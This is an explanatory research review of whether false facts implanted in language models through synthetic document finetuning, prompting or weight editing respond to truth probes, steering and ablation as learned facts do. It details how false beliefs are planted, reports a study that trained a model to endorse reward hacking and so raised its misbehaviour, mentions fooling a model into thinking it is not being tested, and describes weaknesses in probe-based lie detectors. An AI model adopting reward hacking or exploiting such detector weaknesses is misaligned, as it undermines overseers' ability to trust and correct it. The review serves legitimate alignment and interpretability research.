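# Do implanted facts respond to steering, ablation and pressure as learned facts do?

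## What is an implanted fact, and what would make it equivalent to a learned one?

An implanted fact is a claim, usually false, that researchers add to a language model after its original training. A learned fact is a claim the model acquired from its pretraining data, the huge body of text on which developers first train it to predict the next word. The standard example in this research is the oven temperature for baking a cake. Recipes mostly call for 350°F, and an ordinary model gives that figure. After researchers train the model on further text in which bakers use 450°F, it answers 450°F.

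A model's statement that cakes bake at 450°F is weak evidence that it believes this, since it may say so only because an instruction told it to play along or because training drilled in one stock sentence. One could also ask it to write control software for a smart oven and check which temperature appears in the code, or argue with it to see whether it changes its answer. One could check whether the numbers it computes while processing "cakes bake at 450°F" resemble those for a true sentence, then change those numbers to see whether the answer shifts as it would for a fact learned in the ordinary way. "Believes" means less here than it does for people. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) uses it to mean only that the model behaves as if it believed the fact.

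A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers, or vector, for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. Each activation can be treated as a point in a space. If the activations for true statements tend to lie to one side of those for false statements, then the line from the middle of the false group to the middle of the true group gives a direction, and we can measure how far along it any activation lies. A belief direction (many papers say "truth direction") separates the statements a model treats as true from those it treats as false. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect such a property without changing the model's computation. Researchers can also change the computation through steering or ablation. Steering means adding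 a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. Ablation means removing an activation's component along a direction, or switching off a part of the model.

### Three ways to put a fact in

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) is the main study of how deeply models absorb implanted facts. It compares three methods of implanting them. The simplest is prompting, which states the fact in the system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's first message, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. To give prompting a fair chance, Slocum and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 system prompts for a fact, as convincing as possible, and kept the one that worked best.

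Knowledge editing changes a chosen fact by directly rewriting selected weights. Well-known methods include ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, and Slocum and colleagues used AlphaEdit. It treats a weight matrix inside one layer as a lookup table that maps a subject to an object, so every edit must be written as a rewrite rule, such as "the best temperature for baking cakes, 350°F → 450°F". The method searches for a layer that holds the old association, records the activations there for the subject and for the old and new objects, and computes a change Δ to the weight matrix W that maps the subject to the new object. To protect everything else, it allows only changes that have no effect on a large sample of other text. If the columns of K are activations from that sample, Δ must satisfy ΔK = 0, so that (W + Δ)K = WK.

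This format suits a claim like "the capital of France is Rome" better than it suits a story. Slocum and colleagues wanted to implant whole stories, so they broke each one into single-sentence claims. A claim like "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" has too little context for the model to connect it with anything, but a fuller sentence mixes other information into the activation that is supposed to represent only the subject. This mismatch probably explains some of the method's poor performance in their results, although many more rewrites per claim brought no consistent improvement.

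The remaining method, synthetic document finetuning (SDF), matters most for comparisons with learned facts. It trains a model on many generated documents that present the implanted fact as true.

### Synthetic document finetuning, step by step

The pipeline starts from a universe context, several paragraphs that describe a world in which the fact holds. In the cake-baking context, professional bakers preheat to 450°F, use frozen butter and add a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. The context also supplies reasons and consequences, because the claim alone leaves open questions that whoever writes the documents must answer consistently. For example, the claim that gravity falls off with the cube of distance doesn't settle whether a year would still last as long.

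A language model then writes the documents in stages. It lists types of document (academic papers, news articles, textbooks), generates ideas for each type, writes them out in full, then criticises and revises the drafts. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which adapts the same kind of pipeline, lists 11 key facts, 75 document types for each fact and 40 ideas for each type, or 33,000 ideas in total. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents per fact at about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens, which cost roughly $80.

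The documents don't have to seem real to implant a fact. When Slocum and colleagues varied the documents' quality, it helped a lot if they were consistent with the universe context and stated the fact directly, but realism hardly mattered. Putting a notice at the top of every document, saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, weakened the implant only for the most absurd facts.

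Before training, they add a short tag to the start of each document and mask it from the loss, the measure of next-token prediction error that training reduces. The model therefore sees the tag but isn't trained to produce it. It learns to write about 450°F ovens when the tag comes first, and is less likely to bring up ovens elsewhere. For the same purpose, they mix in 40,000 ordinary web texts, the same as the number of tagged documents. Without these two measures, the model mentions the implanted fact in loosely related conversations. One model trained on a false story about the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, gave Relyvrio as its example when a user asked how the US drug regulator assesses treatments for rare neurological diseases.

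The training uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. The rank, which is the number of columns in B, limits how complicated the change can be. Slocum and colleagues normally used rank 64. Rank 1 did much worse after one pass through the documents but recovered after ten, so a very small change to the weights can implant a false fact if the training goes on long enough.

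SDF is applied to a finished chat model. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) calls SDF the standard tool for setting a model's beliefs, but regards applying it at this stage as a shortcut. The faithful procedure would mix the documents into pretraining, or into a stage soon after it, and then repeat all the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, which is too slow and expensive to do for every change to the documents. With the shortcut, the model acquires an implanted fact after its assistant training, whereas it acquired its learned facts before. The shortcut also has side effects, including reality drift, a finetuned model's growing tendency to treat unrelated fictional or invented entities as real.

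A newer variant combines SDF with prompting. Sutradhar and Roger trained a single small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact stated in a prompt tag before it. They hoped the model would then treat any new fact in the tag as something it already knew. On simple questions about facts absent from its training, the original model acted on the tagged fact without citing the prompt as its source 9% of the time. After training on ten thousand facts, it did so 86% of the time.

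### Twenty-four false facts

For their main experiments, Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta. They sorted the facts into four plausibility classes by how strongly each one contradicts the model's prior knowledge.

| Class | What stands against the fact | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Basic science or history | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
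| Subtle | Technical knowledge, on a closer look | 5 | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Before-cutoff | Reports of a recent event in the training data | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV tour in 2022 |
| After-cutoff | Nothing, since the event postdates the training data | 5 | The uprising against Assad in December 2024 failed |

The cake fact counts as egregious, as do the claims that honeybees break the sound barrier and that Western intelligence agencies made up the Berlin Wall. The classes are rules of thumb, and Slocum and colleagues also tried a finer method. They gave the unmodified model a choice between the true and false versions of each fact and recorded the log-probability it assigned to the false one. This log-probability predicted fairly well how firmly the fact would be implanted, with r² near 0.6 on most of their measures. Asking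 the model to rate the fact's plausibility from 1 to 10 worked less well.

They judged what they call belief depth by three criteria. Generality is whether the model uses the fact in tasks and reasoning only indirectly related to it. Robustness is whether the belief survives the model's own scrutiny and direct challenge. Internal representation is how closely the model's activations for the implanted claim resemble its activations for true statements.

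The tests of generality gave the model tasks that depended on the implanted fact but did not mention it. For the cake fact, one task asked for smart oven code, another asked about temperature safety rules in commercial bakery kitchens, and a third asked for a rough estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. That budget depends on how long the ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. A second language model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one, and Slocum and colleagues dropped the ambiguous cases. Models given the facts through prompting or SDF applied them in these tasks, but less reliably when the fact was egregious and the task was practical, like writing the oven code. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often implanting one aspect of a story without the rest.

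Implanted facts sometimes transferred to quite different tasks. In one implanted story, traders unconsciously place orders at prices set by Fibonacci ratios, an effect discovered by the fictitious Dr. Elena Marconi. When asked to repair a failing trading algorithm, the SDF model built the invented effect into its design and cited Marconi's research. The task description hinted that traders cluster around certain percentage levels but did not mention Marconi, so the model was drawing on more than the prompt.

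This generality seems to come from the variety of the documents. Slocum and colleagues held the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts had generated them. At the low extreme, the documents were only paraphrases of the universe context. Results on direct questions barely changed with variety, but generality scores rose steeply. So two models can answer "450°F" about equally reliably even though one is much worse at working out what follows from it.

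Prompting scores well on generality, but a prompted model has the claim in front of it and may simply be complying, so generality should be treated with caution as a sign of belief. Robustness separates prompting from SDF more clearly. Facts implanted by SDF mostly withstood pressure that prompted facts did not, though egregious facts held up less well. Ordinary probes hardly distinguish the two methods, because they classify most facts from either one as true, except the most egregious.

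### Two kinds of equivalence

An implanted fact can be equivalent to learned facts in two senses. It is equivalent *for an instrument* if the instrument's reading for it falls within the range of readings for learned facts. The instrument could be a probe, a multiple-choice quiz or a judge model that grades answers. It is equivalent *under an intervention* if the same intervention at the same strength changes the model's treatment of implanted and learned facts by the same amount. The intervention could be steering along a belief direction, ablation, a hostile argument or further training. Both kinds of equivalence depend on the instrument or intervention chosen. An implanted fact may pass one probe and fail a more discriminating one, or hold up like a learned fact in debate but not under steering.

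*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger et al., 2021) describes a toy network in which a probe can recover a value that has no effect on the output. The network takes three digits i, j and k and computes i + j, i + j + k, and k as inner values. Its output copies the second value and gives the other two a weight of zero. For the input 2, 3, 4, the inner values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first inner value recovers i + j perfectly, but overwriting that value with 50 leaves the output at 9 because its weight is zero.

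A second network could have the same inner values but add the first and last to get its output, 5 + 4 = 9. For every input, the two networks have the same inner values and output, so no probe or quiz could tell them apart. Overwriting the first value with 50 changes the second network's output to 54 but leaves the original network's output at 9.

Large models are messier, but the same caution applies to them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that a successful probe shows that information is present in the activations but leaves open whether the model depends on it; some of it may be left over from earlier processing. Comparing outputs can mislead too. According to *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, two networks may agree on one set of inputs only because those inputs are easy, and disagree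 on unfamiliar ones. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions for treating something inside a model as a representation of belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across domains, and use. One can largely check the first three by reading activations, but testing for use requires intervening on the representation to see how it affects the output.

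*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) comes close to showing one kind of equivalence without the other in a real model. The paper studies reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Models that learn to do this can become badly behaved in general. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find and patch loopholes. The model then endorsed this view under direct questioning, in related tasks and in debate. They then intervened with reinforcement learning on coding problems with exploitable tests. If the model had really absorbed the view, learning to cheat should have had little effect on its wider behaviour. A prompt stating much the same view during training did limit that effect, but the documents did not. Models trained on the documents scored 0.37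 to 0.55 for misaligned behaviour across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had neither the documents nor the prompt.

The comparison only partly fits the definition, because no model in the study had learned the tolerant view of reward hacking from pretraining, and the view is more a value judgement than a fact. Nobody knows how a learned version would have responded. Jose and Stastny also found that documents could steer later training when they introduced a new association, in this case between reward hacking and certain ethical stances. Steering was harder when the documents had to override an existing association, as an egregious fact must.

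### Why the difference matters

Researchers implant false beliefs, about cakes for example, to build stand-ins for models that acquired a belief or a habit naturally. They call these stand-ins model organisms, by analogy with laboratory mice. An implanted belief can also set up a situation that is hard to stage, for instance by convincing a model during a safety test that it is not being tested. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) states that research on model organisms assumes they are representative enough of deployed models for the findings to carry over. For a tool that only reads activations, it may be enough that implanted and natural beliefs are equivalent under that tool. Anyone who practises steering on implanted beliefs in order to correct or expose natural ones needs the two to be equivalent under steering.

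A lie detector should not flag a model for saying that cakes bake at 450°F if the model believes it, because the statement is an honest mistake. The same statement is much closer to a lie if the model still treats 350°F as true. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that SDF does not establish which of these two models researchers have produced. After the training, they must still determine what the model believes, using essentially the same methods they would use on an unaltered model.

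There is already reason to doubt that built models are interchangeable with natural ones, or even with one another. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to make 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about cake baking. They tuned the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often in their answers, but interpretability tools still uncovered the quirk far more easily in some of these models than in others. The models that had learned it in the most natural way, from examples mixed into their regular post-training data, were often among the hardest to interpret.

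## If a probe reads an implanted fact as true, why test further?

The main reason to test further is that most of the facts that Slocum and colleagues only stated in a prompt also passed the probe test, although the models often dropped them when challenged. If a probe reads a fact as true whether it was stated in a prompt or implanted by SDF, its reading can't show that a model holds an implanted fact as it holds a learned one.

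### How the standard truth probe works

Slocum and colleagues built the probe's training data from DBpedia14, a dataset that sorts real things into 14 categories such as company, artist and plant. Each training item contains a sentence about one of these things, for example that Líneas Aéreas La Urraca was a Colombian airline, and two categories, one of which the assistant then names. The airline item counts as true if the assistant names "company" and false if it names "plant".

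They used 200 such items and recorded the activation at the final token, at layer 35 of the edited Llama 70B model. The probe itself is a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and converts the total into a probability that the item is true:

p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training chooses w and b so that true items get high probabilities and false items low ones. The weights w then form a belief direction, since the probe gives a statement a higher probability of being true when its activation lies further along w. None of the training items were about implanted facts, so the probe can judge implanted facts only by what they share with sentences about airlines and plants. Slocum and colleagues checked that the probe also worked on other sets of simple true and false statements.

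The test of an implanted fact used 40 two-option multiple-choice questions about it. One question asks for the equation of gravitational attraction and offers the inverse square law and the inverse cube law. Each question was made into two items, one in which the assistant picks the true answer and one in which it picks the implanted answer. The implant succeeded on a question only if the probe classified the implanted answer as true and the original answer as false. This rule is sensible because a model that had merely become credulous might represent both answers as true, which would not count as success.

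Except on the most egregious facts, both prompting and SDF did well by this standard, meaning that the probe classified the implanted facts as true and the original facts as false. However, the result depends somewhat on format. When Slocum and colleagues put the same facts into ordinary chat exchanges, the implanted versions scored less well, and the unmodified model also scored high on the false facts, so the probe probably didn't carry over properly to that format.

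They also repeated the test with a system prompt telling the model that its finetuning had included something false and that it should answer according to what it really believed. This lowered the probe's readings more for prompted facts than for SDF facts, so the probe was more informative when the model had been given a reason to doubt the fact.

### A probe trained to catch implanted facts

An implanted fact could look more like a true statement than a false one and still differ from true statements in a way the standard probe never learned to detect. To look for such a difference, Slocum and colleagues trained an "adversarial probe" directly on implanted facts.

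They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model that made implanting so many at once practical. They also collected 20 facts that they did not implant, for 60 topics in total. They trained a probe on layer 15 activations to separate true statements from false ones, using 59 topics for training and the remaining one for testing, and repeated this for each topic. When cake baking is left out, the probe sees no statements about cakes in training, so it can detect the false temperature only through a feature that this falsehood shares with other falsehoods and that true statements lack.

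The 20 implanted truths are meant to prevent the probe from classifying facts by whether they were implanted. SDF may leave a mark on any fact it implants, true or false, because the model learned it recently and from machine-written documents. A probe trained only on implanted falsehoods and ordinary truths could detect that mark instead of whether the model believes the fact.

The adversarial probe separated most of the implanted falsehoods from true statements, but it missed all the after-cutoff facts and three of the five before-cutoff facts. Slocum and colleagues describe the facts it missed as linearly indiscriminable from genuine knowledge. When they removed the implanted truths from the training data, the probe caught more of the before-cutoff facts, but two of them still passed to a substantial degree, as did all the after-cutoff facts. SDF therefore leaves a detectable trace, but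 the trace wasn't enough for the probe to identify the most plausible facts as implanted.

When a probe reads an implanted fact as true, that is weaker evidence than the word "indiscriminable" suggests. The probe had only 59 topics to learn from, and because these excluded the tested topic, it could not find a direction specific to that fact. The facts from after the model's knowledge cutoff were also easy cases, because Slocum and colleagues had picked surprising news events. A false version in which the event never happened tended to sound plausible even before training.

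### What the adversarial probe picked up

To find out what the probe relied on, Slocum and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable kind of text. The researchers trained a version of the adversarial probe on all 60 topics, measured how closely its direction aligned with each feature's, and read examples for the 20 features that aligned most strongly, whether positively or negatively.

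Some of these features were ones we would hope to find. A feature that responds to conspiracy theories and one that responds to false claims about geography and history, such as Toronto being the capital of Canada, both pointed towards "false". So did a feature for hypothetical physics scenarios, such as a baseball pitched at 90% of the speed of light. A feature for words like "true" and "false" used as labels, which fits the task, pointed towards "true". So did two stranger features, one that responds to things being statistically normal and one that responds to traditional or cautious choices.

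This "normalness" probably comes from the documents, which presented the implanted facts as surprising discoveries and used words for surprise and shock much more often than ordinary web text does. A probe could pick up on that wording without detecting any disbelief, and Slocum and colleagues warn that being distinguishable doesn't mean a fact is disbelieved. The what-if feature is harder to dismiss, because if a model represents the inverse cube law in the way it represents an imaginary baseball game, it may not quite believe the law. But the likeness could also come from the subject matter, since several egregious facts would suit a thought experiment.

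Even a harmless mark could eventually matter, because a capable model that knew about SDF might notice it and infer that the fact was false.

### Counting words for falsity

Sutradhar and Roger needed a readout even more than Slocum and colleagues did, because their model takes each new fact from a tag in the prompt and may only be following that tag. Their method, prompt-conditioned SDF, computes the training loss on the documents but not on the tag. Their main mixture has about 527,000 examples covering 1,025 facts.

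Documents make up 94% of the mixture. Some come with true facts, so that the model does not learn to treat the tag as a sign that what follows is false. The rest of the mixture is ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag, or a fact unrelated to the request. Sutradhar and Roger trained the new model on the original model's answers to these requests, which teaches it to behave normally when the tag is empty and to ignore an irrelevant fact.

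The trained model still sometimes wrote phrases like "the provided facts state that", so the researchers added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag, even in its reasoning. They acknowledge that this makes its behaviour weaker evidence of belief, because the model may have learned only to stop mentioning the tag.

So Sutradhar and Roger also looked at the activations, using a tool called the Jacobian lens. A language model's last step turns its final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The lens lets researchers apply this step to earlier layers. For each layer, they fit a matrix that converts its activations into the form the last step takes as input. The top-scoring tokens show which words the activation points towards, including words that never appear in the answer. Sutradhar and Roger counted words like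 "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" among the top ten tokens at each position. They included Chinese equivalents because the lens often turns up Chinese words in Qwen models.

The comparison is least confounded at the end of the tag, where every model has just processed the fact and none has started to answer. The figures are averages over layers 16 to 28 of Qwen3-8B.

| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words among the top ten |
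|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| SDF on a single fact | The false fact it was trained on | 0.006 |
| SDF on a single fact | False facts from other SDF models | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False | 0.013 |

In an ordinary SDF model, a probe reads other false facts as false but not the implanted one, as one would expect if training had changed how the model treats that fact in particular. In the prompt-conditioned model, the probe detects little falsity in anything inside the tag.

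That count may be low because the model takes the tagged facts to be true, or because training dulled its reaction to falsehoods generally. Sutradhar and Roger tested this with false statements from another dataset, placed in the system prompt without the tag. The original model averaged 1.74 falsity words and the trained models 0.31 to 0.34, so training did cause some general dulling. Inside the tag, however, the trained models' count fell to 0.01 or less, compared with 1.46 for the original model. Sutradhar and Roger also fitted a new lens to each trained model, in case finetuning had made the old one unreliable, and got the same results.

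The count of falsity words is a poor guide to how firmly the model holds a particular fact. The comparison between models comes out as expected, since the original model has the highest count and almost never keeps a false fact under push-back. Across facts within the prompt-conditioned model, though, the correlation between the count and holding firm was 0.03, effectively zero. After reinforcement learning it was −0.37, so the model tended to hold a fact less often when its count was higher. The prompt-conditioned model also gives way more easily than the ordinary SDF models, although their counts for the facts they are supposed to believe are almost equally low.

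### What probes show when a model plays a role

Role-play is a useful check on probes because the model says false things that it presumably doesn't believe. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, such as Charles Darwin and a generic Athenian chronicler. For each character, they wrote false statements the character would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, and false statements the character would have rejected. They scaled the probe's output so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

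After finetuning on 300 answers in character, the model identified itself as the character 98% of the time, but the probe's readings for the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05. Prompting also changed what the model said but had little effect on the readings, although they fell less for claims the character would have believed than for other falsehoods. Open Character Training, a more intensive procedure that trains the model on a written account of the character's outlook and then on self-descriptions in character, raised the readings by 0.124. The largest change came from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, here giving bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave much more widely. Readings for denials of historical atrocities and praise of those responsible rose by 0.28.

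This seems to conflict with the earlier result that prompting could make the standard probe read a false fact as true, but the prompts were very different. Slocum and colleagues used prompts that argued for a specific false fact, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues described a person and an era and left the model to work out what that person would think. Perhaps the probe's reading changes when the model is told that something is true, and much less when the model is asked to play someone who believes it. The two groups also placed the statements in different parts of the conversation, but Sturgeon and colleagues got much the same results with either placement.

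Higher probe readings did not always mean that a model stood by false claims more often. The misaligned model's readings had risen more than twice as far as those of models with Open Character Training, but it stood by false claims in 56% of challenges, while they stood by their character's false beliefs in 62%. The finetuned characters were more likely to stand by statements with higher readings, but the correlation was only 0.21.

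The more intensive kinds of training also rotated the truth direction. On a scale where 1 means two directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles, the directions before and after training scored about 0.58 for emergent misalignment and 0.40 for Open Character Training. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore trained a new probe for each finetuned model, because using the original model's probe could make a rotated direction look like a changed belief.

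In a later study, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical about the probes themselves. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, half from the ordinary assistant and half from personas that deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They tried eight probes from earlier work and scored each by the chance that it would rank a true answer above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. On Llama 3.3 70B, most probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94.

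Every false answer came after a persona prompt and every true one after the standard assistant prompt, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting which prompt was used. When von Klinski and colleagues put both answers after the same persona prompt, one probe's score fell from 0.862 to 0.438 and another's from 0.901 to 0.328, which is worse than guessing. A few probes still scored well.

They then built tests that set truth against things that usually accompany it. In one, earlier examples in the prompt make the false answer the more likely continuation. Another gives the model a character who privately holds a false belief. In a third, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the probe must compare "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. All but one of the earlier probes tended to rank the wrong answer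 higher, and the exception was a probe whose readings tend to come out backwards.

Von Klinski and colleagues fixed much of this by adding training questions whose system prompts call for the wrong answer, so that the true answer and the compliant answer differ. Their probe scored 0.976 with the shared persona prompt and passed all three tests perfectly. They expect other confounders to turn up, and a result on another model, Gemma 4, supports this. An earlier probe on that model did almost perfectly on the three tests but scored only 0.171 with the shared persona prompt.

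The standard probe that Slocum and colleagues used was not among those tested, but its training data had the same weakness, since the correct category was also the answer an obedient model would normally give. With a prompted fact, the system prompt instructs the model to assert the false claim, so a probe that partly tracks compliance would read the claim as true whether or not the model believed it. An SDF model has no such instruction to obey. Its training did make the implanted claim more likely as text, but the two versions of a truth probe trained on simple statements scored very well on the likelihood test (0.982 and 1.000) and very poorly on the compliance test (0.070 and 0.105). As far as likelihood and compliance are concerned, a probe result that reads an SDF fact as true is therefore more credible than one that reads a prompted fact as true.

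### Does the model use what the probe reads?

Even a probe that tracked truth perfectly could be reading something that doesn't affect the model's output, as in the toy network that adds digits. The same can happen in trained models. *Before the Choice* (2026), a paper on how to study what models represent before they make a decision, cites Ravichander and colleagues (2021), whose probes accurately detected properties that the models did not need for their task. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) do not regard any single technique, including behavioural tests, as enough to verify what a model believes.

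In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features a truth probe reads are the ones the model uses to answer. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer incorrectly when judging factual statements as true or false, and applied an existing truth probe to its activations. Using a sparse autoencoder, they ranked the model's features twice, once by how closely each feature lined up with the probe's weights and once by how much a small change in the feature would alter the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

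They then ablated features by subtracting their contribution from the activations while the model ran. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer in 13% of cases, and removing 54 changed it in 27%. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed it in 6%, and removing random features changed it in 1%. But the features that only the probe relied on affected the probe's reading about five times as much as the features on both lists did. The probe's reading could therefore change a lot while most of the model's answers stayed the same.

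The experiment tested only learned facts, in one fairly small model on one task. It still bears on the "normalness" feature, because Slocum and colleagues found that feature much as Tiwari and colleagues made their first ranking, by measuring how well features lined up with the probe. A feature can rank high by this measure and have little effect on the model's answers. To find out whether an implanted fact depends on "normalness", or on its resemblance to a what-if, researchers would have to remove those features and see whether the model still answers 450°F.

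## How are steering and ablation carried out on a belief direction?

Tiwari and colleagues subtracted individual features from a model's activations, which showed what its answers depended on. Researchers can run a simpler version of that experiment with a belief direction. They find the direction, change the activations along it while the model runs, and check whether the answer changes. Much of the procedure comes from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which studied Meta's LLaMA-2 models.

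### Finding the direction

The method starts with a set of true and false sentences that the model can easily judge. Marks and Tegmark used sentences about which country a city is in, and added "not" to each one to make a second set that would separate truth from likelihood. Among the original sentences, the true ones tend to be more likely text (r = 0.85). The correlation reverses in the negated set (r = −0.63), because the model still assigns France the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". A direction that separates true from false in both sets must therefore rely on something besides likelihood.

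Researchers must then choose the token and layer at which to record activations. Marks and Tegmark narrowed the choice by patching, or copying an activation from one run of a model into another. They saved the model's activations on a prompt that ended by asking whether "The city of Toronto is in Canada" was true. Then they ran the model on the same prompt with Chicago in place of Toronto, and swapped in the saved activations one at a time. If a swap made "TRUE" more likely relative to "FALSE", the answer depended on something in that activation.

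Swapping activations had an effect at the city's name, at the end of the statement (its last word and full stop), and at the end of the prompt, where the activation already indicated the answer. Marks and Tegmark considered the end of the statement the most likely place for the model to represent the statement's truth. They built the direction in LLaMA-2-13B from layer 15 activations recorded at the full stop. They presented each statement alone, without any instruction to judge it.

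The right layer to steer or ablate depends on the model and the task. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks and in later layers for reasoning tasks.

The simplest way to turn the recordings into a direction is to subtract one average from the other:

v = μ_true − μ_false

One can also train a classifier, such as the logistic regression behind the standard probe, and use its weights as the direction. This direction can differ a lot from the difference of means, because a classifier gives less weight to dimensions in which statements vary for reasons unrelated to truth. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and both average 2 higher for true statements than for false ones. The difference of means is (2, 2). Suppose also that, among statements with the same truth value,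 the two numbers vary independently, with variances of 4 and 1. Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard classifier, divides each difference by that number's variance and gets (0.5, 2). Giving the less noisy number more weight helps classify statements. But used as a steering vector, (0.5, 2) mostly changes the second number, even though true and false statements differ equally in both on average.

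### Adding the direction and removing it

For the formulas it helps to scale v to length 1. The product v·h then measures how far the activation h lies along the direction, which we can call its component. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies how models decline requests, uses the standard form of both operations. Steering adds a multiple α of the direction:

h′ = h + αv

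Ablation subtracts whatever component the activation already has:

h′ = h − (v·h)v

A variant of ablation then sets the component to a neutral value m, such as its average over a balanced set of true and false statements:

h′ = h − (v·h)v + mv

For example, suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and a true statement has the activation h = (2, 6). The component of h along v is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 6. If true statements average 6 and false ones average 4, then m is 5.

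| Operation | New activation | Component along v |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 6) | 6 |
| Steering with α = −2 | (0.8, 4.4) | 4 |
| Ablation | (−1.6, 1.2) | 0 |
| Resetting to the neutral mean | (1.4, 5.2) | 5 |

Steering has moved the true statement to where the average false one lies. Steering every statement would move them all by the same amount, leaving true and false ones as far apart as before. Ablation and resetting give every statement the same component, so this direction no longer distinguishes true statements from false ones. Ablation sets that component to 0, which here lies well beyond the average false statement, so the model might treat an ablated statement as very false rather than as neutral. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) warns that ablation can move an activation to a meaningless position, and reports a model that produced nonsense as a result. Resetting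 the component to its mean is meant to avoid this.

Ablation at a single layer may also fail because later layers can write the removed component back. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) therefore took a direction found at layer 40, which was linked to answers that went badly wrong, and removed it at all 80 layers of a model. These answers fell from 21 of 50 to 9 in one half of the experiment and from 23 of 50 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction changed the wording of most answers but did not remove the behaviour.

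Researchers measure the strength α in different units, some in multiples of the gap between the true and false averages and others as a fraction of the activation's length. Too high a strength damages the text. When Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, doubled the strength in one model, the model often followed an answer with "Nope" or "notwithstanding". They used ten validation examples to choose the fewest layers and the lowest strength that worked while the text still sounded natural.

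### What a change in the answer can show

To score an intervention, Marks and Tegmark gave the model two labelled examples, then asked it to label a statement about a Spanish word's meaning "TRUE" or "FALSE". They added the direction at the end of false statements or subtracted it at the end of true ones, and measured the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". They scaled the result so that 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labels steered false statements "TRUE" as confidently as unsteered true ones. For example, if false statements averaged −0.6 and true ones 0.6, raising the false ones to 0.42 would score 1.02 / 1.2 = 0.85. Log-odds work better than this difference in probabilities for comparing one fact with another.

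None of the directions came from sentences about Spanish words, so they had to work on a new subject. Marks and Tegmark built some from the sentences about cities and others from comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They also built directions from text that was neither true nor false and differed only in how likely its last token was.

| Source of the direction | Method | 13B model: false to true | 13B model: true to false | 70B model: false to true | 70B model: true to false |
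|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

In the smaller model, steering with the difference of means changed answers much more than steering with the logistic regression direction, although the two classified the Spanish sentences about equally well. But the larger effect could simply mean that the difference of means disrupted the model more. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) controlled for this by comparing directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences equally. It tested three newer models and a range of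 directions between a classifier's and the difference of means. For truthfulness, the direction that classified best changed the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. If steering with a probe's weights barely affected an implanted fact, the choice of direction might therefore be the reason.

Steering tests whether adding a direction is sufficient to change the answer, while ablation tests whether the direction is necessary for the answer by removing it and checking whether the answer is lost. A positive result on one test does not imply a positive result on the other.

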